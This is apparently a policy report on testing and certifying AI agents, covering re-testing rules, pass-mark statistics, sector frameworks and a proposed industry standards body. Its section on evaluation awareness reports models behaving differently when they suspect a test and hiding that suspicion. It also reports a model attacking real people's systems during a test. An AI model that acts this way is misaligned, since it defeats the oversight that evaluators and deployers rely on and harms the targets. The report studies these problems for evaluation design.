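Outside testers don't automatically get to test each update. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI had tested Mythos 5, but Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release. A buyer relying on AISI's findings about Mythos 5 would have had no equivalent evidence about Mythos 5.1 on release day.

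Frequent releases add to the difficulty. If a shared test took three weeks to run, its result for the model that Anthropic documented on 1 September would have arrived on the day of the next system card. Repeating every test after every change is therefore unrealistic, and a standard needs to say which changes call for which tests. For the airline, reasonable rules might be:

| Change | Who tells whom | What to test again |
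|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Developer tells the builder, who tells the airline and the test's holder | The whole shared test, then the airline's acceptance test |
| Different safeguards, or a compressed version of the model | Developer or cloud company tells the builder, who tells the airline | Security, refusals and a sample of ordinary cases |
| New instructions, memory or control loop | Builder tells the airline and the holder | A sample of ordinary cases, and the whole test if results move |
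| New tool or higher refund limit | Whoever makes the change tells the other party | Every task that could use the tool or limit, plus attacks on it |
| New source of documents | Airline tells the builder | Prompt injection through that source |
| New refund policy | Airline tells the builder | The affected cases, after experts update the answers |

The shared result and the airline's own result can expire separately. If the airline raises its refund limit from $300 to $1,000, the builder's shared score still applies to the product the holder tested, but the airline's acceptance test no longer covers the agent its customers use. If the builder changes the model, both results are out of date. A published score should therefore name the exact model and harness versions, and the holder should mark it expired when either changes in a way that requires a full test.

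Even a change in wording is worth a small test. El Filali and Bedar note that details as minor as text spacing can shift a model's performance considerably. They also distinguish tests that rank products from tests that check whether a change has broken something. In the second kind, how the score changes matters more than the score itself.

Running the same tasks before and after a change makes small differences in an agent's performance easier to detect. Suppose an agent gets 380 of 400 refund tasks right before an update and 368 after it. From the totals alone, 95% and 92%, the difference could plausibly be due to chance. But if 15 tasks that used to pass now fail and only three that used to fail now pass, chance would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time. The airline should look at those 15 tasks before it accepts the update, since they may all involve baggage.

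This only works if the old version is still available when the new one arrives. Contracts should give the airline advance notice and a period in which it can run both. They should also cover changes that a supplier might consider too small to mention. The airline can repeat a fixed set of cases every week to catch unreported changes.

### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, also takes its figures from pre-release testing. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also covers this result. A model's recognition or suspicion that it is in a test is called evaluation awareness.

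The figure is easy to over-interpret, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't. The figure also doesn't show how often the model has the same suspicion in real use. If the model also suspected a test in 90% of ordinary conversations, the suspicion would barely distinguish tests from real use, so it couldn't explain much difference in behaviour between them. A rate of only 5% would be more worrying.

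A model could suspect every test and still not change its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls a model evaluation-invariant if it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little in the system card about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

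Evidence from other models is mixed on whether testing makes a model look safer than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, so awareness had made the model look safer. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use and found that all six models did worse in the evaluations. Testers therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a few points for awareness.

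Hsu and Arnesen, who work on alignment at OpenAI, found that telling an agent what an evaluation was testing substantially raised its success when the stated objective was right and lowered it when the objective was wrong. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. A refund agent that thinks a test is about politeness might approve a claim it should refuse, and one that knows the test is about identity checks might perform them more carefully than usual.

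peralice's experiment fits this pattern. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in one artificial environment, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line moved Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The line gives away something about the objective as well as the fact of a test. It is one environment and a few days' work, which peralice calls very tentative, but the contrast suggests that a check for awareness on one version may not hold for the next.

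A widely known standard could be especially easy for models to recognise, because papers, news stories and forum posts about it would enter training data, along with its sample tasks. Even new secret tasks would look familiar if every builder's agent faced the same fictional airline, tool names and style of simulated customer. Published grading rules would also reveal the test's purpose to a model, which is the information that mattered most in Hsu and Arnesen's experiments. Openness therefore lets outsiders check a test but also makes the test easier for models to recognise.

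A model may recognize a test without disclosing it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from a policy institute, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic has also acknowledged that Mythos 5 doesn't always express such awareness. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to detect unspoken awareness and to test how the model behaves when they suppress it. An airline using a closed model can't do either, so it would depend on the developer or an assessor with that access.

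Bad test results are informative even when an agent suspects it is in a simulation. After Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during an AISI test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An agent that pays a forged claim in a test has shown that it can make that mistake, but refusing the claim in a test doesn't show that it would refuse one from a real customer.

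For ordinary refund work, the airline can make its tests harder to recognise by using its own tools and real requests, with personal details removed but typing errors left in. It can also compare test results with live conversations once the agent starts work. If the agent skips the identity check in five of 1,000 test conversations and 20 of 1,000 similar live ones, the test understates how often the agent fails, whether or not this is because the agent recognised it as a test. The airline should then base the refund limit on the live figure.

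## How pass marks differ between sectors

A valid test produces a score, but someone still has to decide whether that score is good enough. The airline might accept a refund agent that gets 98% of eligible refunds right, but a hospital that set the same pass mark for an agent that orders medication would be accepting one wrong order in fifty.

### What a mistake costs, and who pays

The airline can work out a rough pass mark from its own accounts. Suppose its staff get 97% of refunds right at a cost of $6 each, the agent costs $1 per refund, and an average mistake costs $150. The agent saves $5 per case, so it can make 5/150, or about 3.3 percentage points, more mistakes than the staff before the airline loses money. That puts the pass mark at about 94%:

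lowest acceptable success rate = staff success rate − (saving per case ÷ cost per mistake)

Suppose a hospital saves the same $5 per medication order, but a serious error costs $50,000 on average. The agent could then make at most one more serious error per 10,000 orders than the people it replaces without losing the hospital money.

The formula treats all losses as if one party bore them. An airline loses money when its agent refunds too much, but the customer loses money when the agent wrongly refuses a claim. If the airline counts only its own losses, it will choose an agent that refuses too often. Patients bear most of the harm from a wrong dose, and they usually have no say in whether the hospital uses an agent. People who depend on a government benefit can't take their claims elsewhere.

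It also matters whether anyone can undo the mistake. The airline can correct most wrong refunds the next day. A hospital can cancel a wrong order only until a nurse gives the drug, so an order for tomorrow morning might reasonably have a lower pass mark than one for immediate use.

The last factor is how well people do the job now. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, a collection of metrics from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), cites a comparison by Paul, Jani and colleagues of 150 emergency cases triaged with AI assistance and 150 triaged in the usual way. Decisions were right 89.3% of the time with AI assistance and 74.7% of the time without it. A pass mark of 90% would have rejected a tool that did much better than existing practice. But a hospital would also need to know whether the remaining errors were more dangerous than the old ones.

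### How many trials a pass mark needs

A high pass mark is expensive to verify. Suppose an agent's true success rate is *p* and its trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is pⁿ. To be 95% confident that the agent is at least that reliable, testers need enough trials that a less reliable agent would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect run:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

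| Reliability to show | Trials with no failure | Trials if one failure is allowed | Expert time for the no-failure test, at 10 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 10 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 50 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 500 hours |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 5,000 hours |

Adding a nine to the required success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, means checking about ten times as many cases. The airline's 98% criterion requires 149 refunds without a mistake, which take about 25 hours to check. The airline can easily manage that, but showing 99.9% would take one person about three months.

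A no-failure test also rejects many good agents. If the airline requires 99%, an agent that is 99.5% reliable has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a mistake. Even one that is 99.9% reliable will fail the test about a quarter of the time. A builder therefore needs an agent much better than the pass mark, or a larger test that allows some failures.

Suppose the hospital wants the medication agent to make fewer than one serious error in 10,000 orders. Testing the agent alone would take 29,956 orders without a serious error. At five minutes per order, that is about 2,500 hours of a pharmacist's time, or more than a year's work.

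The hospital could instead have a pharmacist approve every order and test the two parts separately. If the pharmacists catch at least 90% of serious errors, the agent needs to be only 99.9% reliable, because they would miss at most 10% of its 0.1% of errors, or one in 10,000 orders. The hospital can show the first figure with 29 planted errors, all caught, and the second with 2,995 orders without a serious error. That cuts the testing by about 90%, although the confidence that both figures hold could be as low as 90%. This approach assumes that pharmacists catch the agent's own errors as readily as planted ones, and that they stay alert when real errors are rare. The second assumption is doubtful, since people tend to relax when a system has been right for months.

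### What breaks the calculation

The trials may not be independent. If the airline reaches 300 trials by running 50 requests six times each, it learns much less than it would from 300 different requests. One way to adjust for this uses the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which CHAI lists among its metrics. It measures how much of the variation in results comes from differences between requests, as opposed to luck within each one. With *m* runs per request,

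effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

If earlier tests gave an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.6, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 75 independent runs. A perfect score would then support a claim of about 96% reliability instead of 99%.

The cases may not represent real use either. If 1% of the hospital's patients are children, a random sample of 299 orders will contain about three for children. If the agent gets all three right, that rules out only success rates below 37%. The hospital needs a separate sample for any group in which mistakes are more likely or more harmful. At the airline, fraudsters look for requests that work and send more of them, so no sample of last year's claims can represent what they will send.

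In their study of military agents, Richard and colleagues point out that a sample can represent the system's behavior as a whole only if testers can put some bounds on what the system might do. An agent chooses its own sources and tools, which loosens those bounds. Each step also affects the next, so variation over a long task can differ from the variation testers measured in single outputs.

The grading has to be more reliable than the agent. A grader that wrongly fails one good result in 200 will produce about 15 false failures in 2,995 trials, too many to tell whether the agent is 99.9% reliable. Retakes can cause the opposite error, passing an agent that should fail. If a builder submits ten versions that are each just short of 99% reliable, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes a 299-trial test.

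When an agent scores close to the pass mark, run-to-run variation can decide whether it passes. CHAI cites work by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus in which single-run success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. That choice alone could decide whether an agent that averages 90% passes a 90% mark.

### What four sectors ask for

Health, government, defence and finance all have recent documents on testing agents, and none of them sets a general numerical pass mark.

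| Sector | Who tests | What they test | When | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health (US coalition) | The developer, the deployer or both, depending on the metric | Task success, tool use, fairness, safety, cost | Before launch, after it or both, depending on the metric | Voluntary |
| Government (Australia) | The agency | Robustness, and how the agent works with its tools, environment and memory | Continuously, with periodic re-validation | "Must", but with no required score |
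| Defence (research paper) | Military test organisations; a separate authority decides on fielding | The model, the agent and the deployed system | As components, after integration and in service | A proposal, not a rule |
| Banking (US regulator) | The bank, whose work examiners review | Whatever the consequences of the use justify | Before deployment and after material changes | A guide for examiners, not binding on banks |

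The health framework divides the work between developers and deployers most precisely. For each metric, CHAI names the phase and the responsible party, and it calls the deployer the "implementer". For example, developers check how often a voice agent says something its policy forbids, while implementers count how many calls it hands to staff after launch. Both measure how many tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule.

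CHAI describes its benchmark values as reference points and tells organisations to set thresholds from a local baseline. A number copied from a research paper into a checklist can easily become a pass mark that nobody has justified. For example, none of the 16 agents that Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested on Agent-SafetyBench scored above 60% for safety, so CHAI warns against treating 60% as a target. CHAI also found no support in the cited study for thresholds of 5% and 8% for the share of callers who hang up.

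CHAI (2026) suggests that a better starting point for safety measures is to ask clinicians how they would supervise a member of staff doing the task. The hospital should then add safety measures for mistakes that an agent might make but a person almost certainly wouldn't, such as carrying on silently when it should have stopped to ask for help. For medication orders, the clinicians' answers might lead to a rule that someone double-checks every dose for a child, while considering the agent's likely mistakes might lead to a test in which the patient's allergy list fails to load.

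A patient-facing medication agent may also need a regulator's approval. According to PYMNTS's *Federal Healthcare Agencies Prepare for Agentic AI*, a US programme called ADVOCATE aims to develop two agents for heart patients, whose tasks include managing medication, and to get authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration within about three years. The authorisation process could eventually produce a pass mark for this kind of agent, but it wouldn't cover the hospital's scheduling agent.

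The most forceful document is the Australian Government's addendum to its AI technical standard, which requires agencies to test whether an agent picks the right tool, passes it accurate values, stays within its access limits and retrieves the right information from memory. Agencies must also measure how often the agent completes its tasks, but the addendum sets no minimum rate, so an agency could measure a 60% success rate and still meet that requirement. The addendum also calls for a second reasoning stage in which AI agents evaluate their own output. This may catch careless slips, but in Huyut's banking experiment a second copy of the model didn't fix the first copy's errors in counting days.

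The problem is hardest in defence, because an enemy will deliberately create situations that the testers didn't sample. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see what such a promise could mean. They found that agents weaken all eight assumptions on which the practices rest, including that behaviour is repeatable and that evidence stays current.

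They conclude that testers can't currently support a broad claim about a whole system, but may be able to support narrower ones as the methods mature. For example, testers might claim that an agent never sends a patrol route through closed airspace within a defined region, rather than that it proposes good routes 99.9% of the time. Ordinary code can enforce the airspace rule, so testers can check that code directly instead of running thousands of exercises. The claim that the routes are good is separate, with its own evidence and expiry date. The airline's $300 refund limit works the same way.

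In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, and the Federal Reserve replaced their main guidance on model risk. The new text excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The agencies planned to ask for information on both (OCC 2026). By July, examiners were already asking banks about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia 2026).

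On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. Its main principle is that controls could increase with the consequences of failure, whatever the technology. A simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors that a bank may weigh, including reversibility, the effect on customers and the agent's permissions. It also says that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. An agent that averages 99.5% could still send a few very large transfers to the wrong account.

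Banks are not expected to assess themselves against the OCC's framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). They can therefore fit their tests to their own uses, but two banks with the same agent could reasonably choose very different pass marks. A prudent bank will probably assess itself against the framework anyway, since its examiner may be using it.

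Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for AI agents on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). The firm and its senior managers remain responsible, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports, so a bank can't pass responsibility to the agent's developer.

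The FCA also offers a service, AI Live Testing, that has no equivalent in the other three sectors' documents. Firms that are ready to use AI in live markets work with the regulator and its technical partner, the testing firm Advai. A second group of firms was due to start in April 2026. Live testing helps with the problem of unrepresentative cases because the customers are real, but it also exposes them to mistakes, so it suits actions that the firm can reverse.

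### What could go into a common core

A common compromise is a general core of tests that every agent takes, with additions for each sector. The documents overlap enough to make a core plausible. CHAI and the Australian Government both want to know whether an agent chooses the right tool and gives it the right input values. Documents from all four sectors address limits on what the agent may do and testing that continues after launch. CHAI borrows many of its metrics from research on shopping, finance, law and software, which suggests that sectors can share test methods even when they can't share pass marks.

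A property can belong in the core if a refund clerk and a pharmacist would grade the same behaviour the same way. Both would fail an agent that used a tool without permission or repeated an order after a timeout, although in the second case the airline would pay the refund twice and the patient might get a double dose.

| Property | What a core test could establish | What the sector has to add |
|---|---|---|
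| Permissions | The harness blocks forbidden actions | Which actions to forbid, and who can approve exceptions |
| Tool use | The agent chooses suitable tools and doesn't repeat completed actions | How serious each wrong action is |
| Consistency | How much results vary between runs | How much variation is acceptable |
| Prompt injection | How many attempts a successful attack takes | What an attacker could gain |
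| Handing over to a person | The agent can stop and pass on a full record | When it must stop |
| Correctness | Very little | The cases, the right answers and the pass mark |

The last row is the most expensive because it needs the expert hours in the sample-size table. One version of the grid in CHAI's framework has 17 metrics for calling tools, which agents do in every sector. It has none for working with data or for passing on context when work changes hands, which are two of its three categories of healthcare skill. The grid marks 32 gaps. CHAI's web version has more risk categories and a separate set of metrics for all kinds of agent. So even CHAI, a health coalition, has found the general part easier to fill in than the part about healthcare.

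A core saves work only if it replaces enough of what each buyer would otherwise do:

total saving = N × (a − r) − C

Here *N* is the number of buyers, *a* is the cost of the tests that each buyer can skip, *r* is what each buyer spends checking that the shared result applies to its own version of the agent, and *C* is the cost of running the core test. Suppose 20 organisations are buying the same agent. The core test costs $100,000, and each buyer spends $3,000 on checking and skips $15,000 of testing. Together they save $140,000 after these costs.

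If the sectors can agree only on terminology, logging and a few permission checks, the core might cost $30,000 and replace $4,000 of work per buyer. Each buyer would still spend $3,000 on checking, and so save only $1,000. The 20 buyers would therefore lose $10,000 between them, while 200 buyers would save $170,000. A thin core can be worthwhile if very many organisations buy the same agent with the same harness, but probably not if each buyer has its own harness, because the checking then costs more.

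### Europe's harmonised standards

The EU is attempting the largest project of this kind. Its harmonised standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems are meant to serve sectors as different as recruitment and credit scoring. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

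In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce the standards by 30 April 2025. The topics included risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The bodies missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the most delayed drafts, including permission to skip a final vote if a draft did well in its public consultation. Their target was then the last quarter of 2026. The first draft to reach consultation, at the end of October 2025, was about quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work more than how well its agent performs.

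The Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties, and the duties for uses such as credit scoring now start in December 2027. If the standards bodies met their revised target, companies would have about a year to apply the standards, less the time the Commission takes to assess and cite them.

The finished standards are unlikely to contain a single pass mark. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance to suit the system's purpose. This is a good rule for a shared core, because a bank can choose its own threshold but must do so before seeing the results. It would be little help to the airline, though, because its refund agent isn't high-risk. The request for the standards also dates from 2023, before agents were common products, so agent builders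 may find that the standards cover little about tools and memory.

### Whether sector rules duplicate work

A builder that sells a customer-service agent to a hospital, a bank and a government agency may have to show all three that the agent calls tools correctly. Much of that work is duplication. Besides costing money, it may lead more teams to skip formal review if every sector adds another set of forms. CHAI reports that staff at one health system had used approved low-code tools to build about three agents for every use case that had passed formal review.

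But some rules that look like duplicates measure different things. An airline would usually like its agent to hand fewer conversations to staff, since each handover costs money. In a hospital, a low handover rate could mean that the agent is handling symptoms it should have passed to a nurse. A common score that rewarded fewer handovers would encourage unsafe behavior in the hospital's agent. CHAI therefore separates handovers that a policy requires, handovers made because the agent is rightly uncertain, and handovers of tasks the agent should have managed. Only the last kind counts as a failure. For voice agents, CHAI also calls for a handover whenever a patient mentions a clinical warning sign, and it exempts this rule from any attempt to improve efficiency.

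People who know the work wrote these rules, and a general committee would probably have missed some of them. CHAI's guide also includes two requirements that an airline test wouldn't need: an authenticated person must confirm an agent's output before it enters a patient's record, and an analytics agent must refuse work that the patient never consented to.

The sectors can reduce the duplication without giving up this knowledge if they accept each other's test records and keep their own grading. Suppose the builder has run its agent through 300 simulated timeouts for the airline and logged every action. A hospital that buys the same agent and harness could check those logs to see whether the agent repeats completed actions, and spend its pharmacists' time on cases about doses and allergies.

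## Why competing firms find a standard hard to agree

A hospital and an airline lose little by sharing a builder's test logs, because they aren't competitors. But the developers of the underlying models compete with each other, so any of them could lose secrets, time or customers through a joint standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless begun planning a standards body together, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). "Frontier" is the field's loose term for the most capable models.

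### From Hassabis's essay to SAFA

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, started the effort in July 2026 with an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a US standards body that industry would mostly pay for and the federal government would oversee. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. A model that scored above certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks would count as frontier-class, and its developer would voluntarily share it for review up to 30 days before release. Once the assessments had proved reliable, frontier-class models would have to pass them before deployment in the US. Some tests would check agents for deception or attempts to get around safeguards.

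*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists endorsements of the idea from Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jack Dorsey of Block, and favourable comments from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes tech regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a stronger body, a federal agency like the FAA, the US aviation regulator, that could block releases from the day it was set up, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped to have his version running before the end of the year.

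The government's half of the plan stalled. Within days of the essay, Bloomberg reported from unnamed sources that the White House was reviewing a similar body, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to design. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) gives the fullest account of what followed, relaying a report in The Information that also relies on unnamed sources. In this account, a draft executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the plan, and the White House told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first. Stan (2026), summarising the same report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives a different but compatible explanation, that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

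The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch a body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI has confirmed the joint work on the record, but SAFA's name, timetable and design come from The Information's unnamed sources.

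SAFA would reportedly support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also work out how developers should carry out the safety commitments they have already made. Much else was undecided in September:

| Question | Reported position |
|---|---|
| Enforcement | Nobody had set out what would happen to a developer that broke the rules |
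| Membership | Undecided; the working group didn't expect to include Meta or most open-model developers in the first round |
| Meaning of "frontier" | SAFA would write the benchmarks that decide it |
| Overlap with CAISI | Some members wanted to add tests to those CAISI already runs, but nobody had settled who would do what |

SAFA doesn't appear to have launched by early December, and no later report seems to answer these questions. Part of the work SAFA was meant to do may already be happening under the White House accord on independent auditors and evaluators.

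Zuckerberg and Huang have a case that doesn't depend on their commercial interests. Huang says predictions of AI destroying humanity are "not grounded on science". If he is right, a body set up to prevent catastrophes would delay useful products for little benefit. Hassabis replies that experts disagree, the stakes are very high, and frontier models already pose cybersecurity problems. The July break-ins during testing support his point about cybersecurity.

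### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates US stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals, watches the market for manipulation and resolves disputes. Members' fees fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join, so a broker can't avoid a rule it dislikes just by leaving.

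Like FINRA, SAFA would be funded by its industry, but it would have no supervisor and membership would be voluntary. A developer that resigned might lose some reputation, but it could keep selling its models. SAFA would also start with only three members, while FINRA has more than 3,000. If the three shared the costs equally and one resigned, SAFA would lose a third of its budget and all of that company's models. Each founder would therefore have more influence over SAFA than almost any broker has over FINRA.

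FINRA has sometimes been lenient even though it has a supervisor. Kahn reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved the label. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine cheaper than compliance. Fines would need to be much larger to deter a company with a leading AI model, and SAFA has no announced power to impose any.

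Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but wants independent audits of compliance and a precise plan for making the rules mandatory. Hassabis's original proposal had at least an outline of such a plan. Without the government, nobody can make SAFA's tests compulsory.

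In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body like FINRA could work, but that the comparison hides several problems. Unlike FINRA's examinations, a test of a frontier model might uncover national-security secrets, such as a new way to attack a power grid. The science of AI testing is also unsettled, and allied governments may not accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards.

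Nguyen and colleagues worry most about who pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings proved far too generous. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore divide the work. Neutral funders outside the industry would pay to write the definitions of "safe" and "tested", developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but neutral funding is hard to find because the companies with the conflict are the ones offering to pay.

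### What a rival could learn from the results

A competitor can learn much more about how a developer built its model from test transcripts than from a pass or fail result. People outside the company often need those transcripts to find faulty tasks and cheating. But a competitor could study a transcript to see how the model breaks up a difficult task, or use many of them for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers worry enough about such copying to cooperate against it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies have been sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect it.

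That cooperation shows rivals can exchange sensitive information through a joint body, but it was an easy case because copying hurts all three. An embarrassing test result, by contrast, hurts one firm and helps the other two. OpenAI and Anthropic did evaluate each other's models in 2025, but only publicly released ones. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from going further.

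Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI follow a simpler version, with published conclusions and some redactions. Neither arrangement gives deployers much information. The airline needs to know that a model tends to believe claims of authorisation, which requires more detail than a rating but less than the developer's full findings. A fourth level, for builders and buyers who sign a confidentiality agreement, would help them without giving every competitor the transcripts.

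Secrecy also affects where the tests run. If SAFA held copies of every unreleased model, it would be an attractive target for spies. Leaving each model on its developer's servers would avoid this but expose the secret test tasks to the developer, so SAFA would have to replace the tasks often. Hassabis suggests quarterly updates at first.

### Who loses time when a model fails

A fixed waiting period would affect competitors roughly equally, but a failed test would help the rivals of the developer that failed. Suppose two developers take turns releasing the best model, with a new release every 45 days, so each leads for 45 days at a time. If both have to wait 30 days for a review, every release comes 30 days later and each developer still leads for 45 days. If only one developer fails and needs 30 days to fix its model, its rival's lead grows from 45 days to 75, and its own next lead shrinks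 from 45 days to 15.

Each company has a reason to prefer tests that its own models pass. It may sincerely believe those are the right tests, because it has spent years studying the risks its own thresholds describe. A strict common limit on cyber ability might have delayed OpenAI's Astra, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 might have broken a strict rule about unverified claims of authorisation. The two companies' thresholds also differ, so a common scale would force at least one to change its rules.

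A company may go to great lengths to protect itself when a standard is being written, as happened with the US electrical code. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of the code, so they recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote it and vote at its annual meeting. Members rejected plastic by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the leading steel firm was not immune from antitrust law for doing this. The campaign was at least nominally about safety, because the steel makers had argued that plastic was a fire hazard.

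A standards body can reduce companies' temptation to push for a standard that favours their own products by setting its pass marks before anyone sees the results and by giving no company a veto. Hassabis wants the body to eventually build its own secret tests without developers' help, but expects it to consult them on the early ones. Because of that consultation, the early tests will probably need the closest outside scrutiny.

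The body could also let a developer release a model that fails one test, either to a small group of customers, much as Anthropic limits Mythos to vetted organisations, or with the failing ability switched off. The developer would then lose less money by failing and have less reason to fight over the pass mark. This works for a dangerous skill such as writing cyberattacks, but less well for a model that deceives its users, since nobody knows how to switch deception off for some customers.

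### Small and open-weight developers

Testing costs depend more on the number of models than on the number of customers. Suppose a full set of tests costs $3 million per model and a developer releases four models a year, for a total of $12 million. That would be 0.06% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 12% for one with $100 million. The smaller company may also have only a few people who can answer the testers' questions.

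In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. 李 reports that some people in the industry share this worry about SAFA, fearing that its rules could keep out competitors, particularly open-source ones.

Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier. That would spare most start-ups and universities, but a small company whose model just crosses the threshold would go from paying nothing to paying for everything. The exemption would also be of little use to the best open-weight developers, whose models are close to the frontier. In July, Kimi K3 from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights, came close to the top American models. SAFA could ease the burden on small developers by charging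 according to revenue, but the founders would then pay nearly all the costs and SAFA would depend on them more.

The harder dispute is over what to test. A developer of closed models can keep safeguards on its own servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. If SAFA tests models together with their safeguards, a closed model might pass while an equally capable open one fails. If it tests models without safeguards, both would fail, even though the closed one might be safe enough as sold.

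Testing each model in the form people will have access to seems to me the right principle, but it is also the rule that would favour SAFA's three founders, whose leading models are all closed.

If the board had real representation from open-weight developers, as Hassabis proposed, the founders would at least have to defend the rule to the people it disadvantages.

### Rules that rivals write together

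Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

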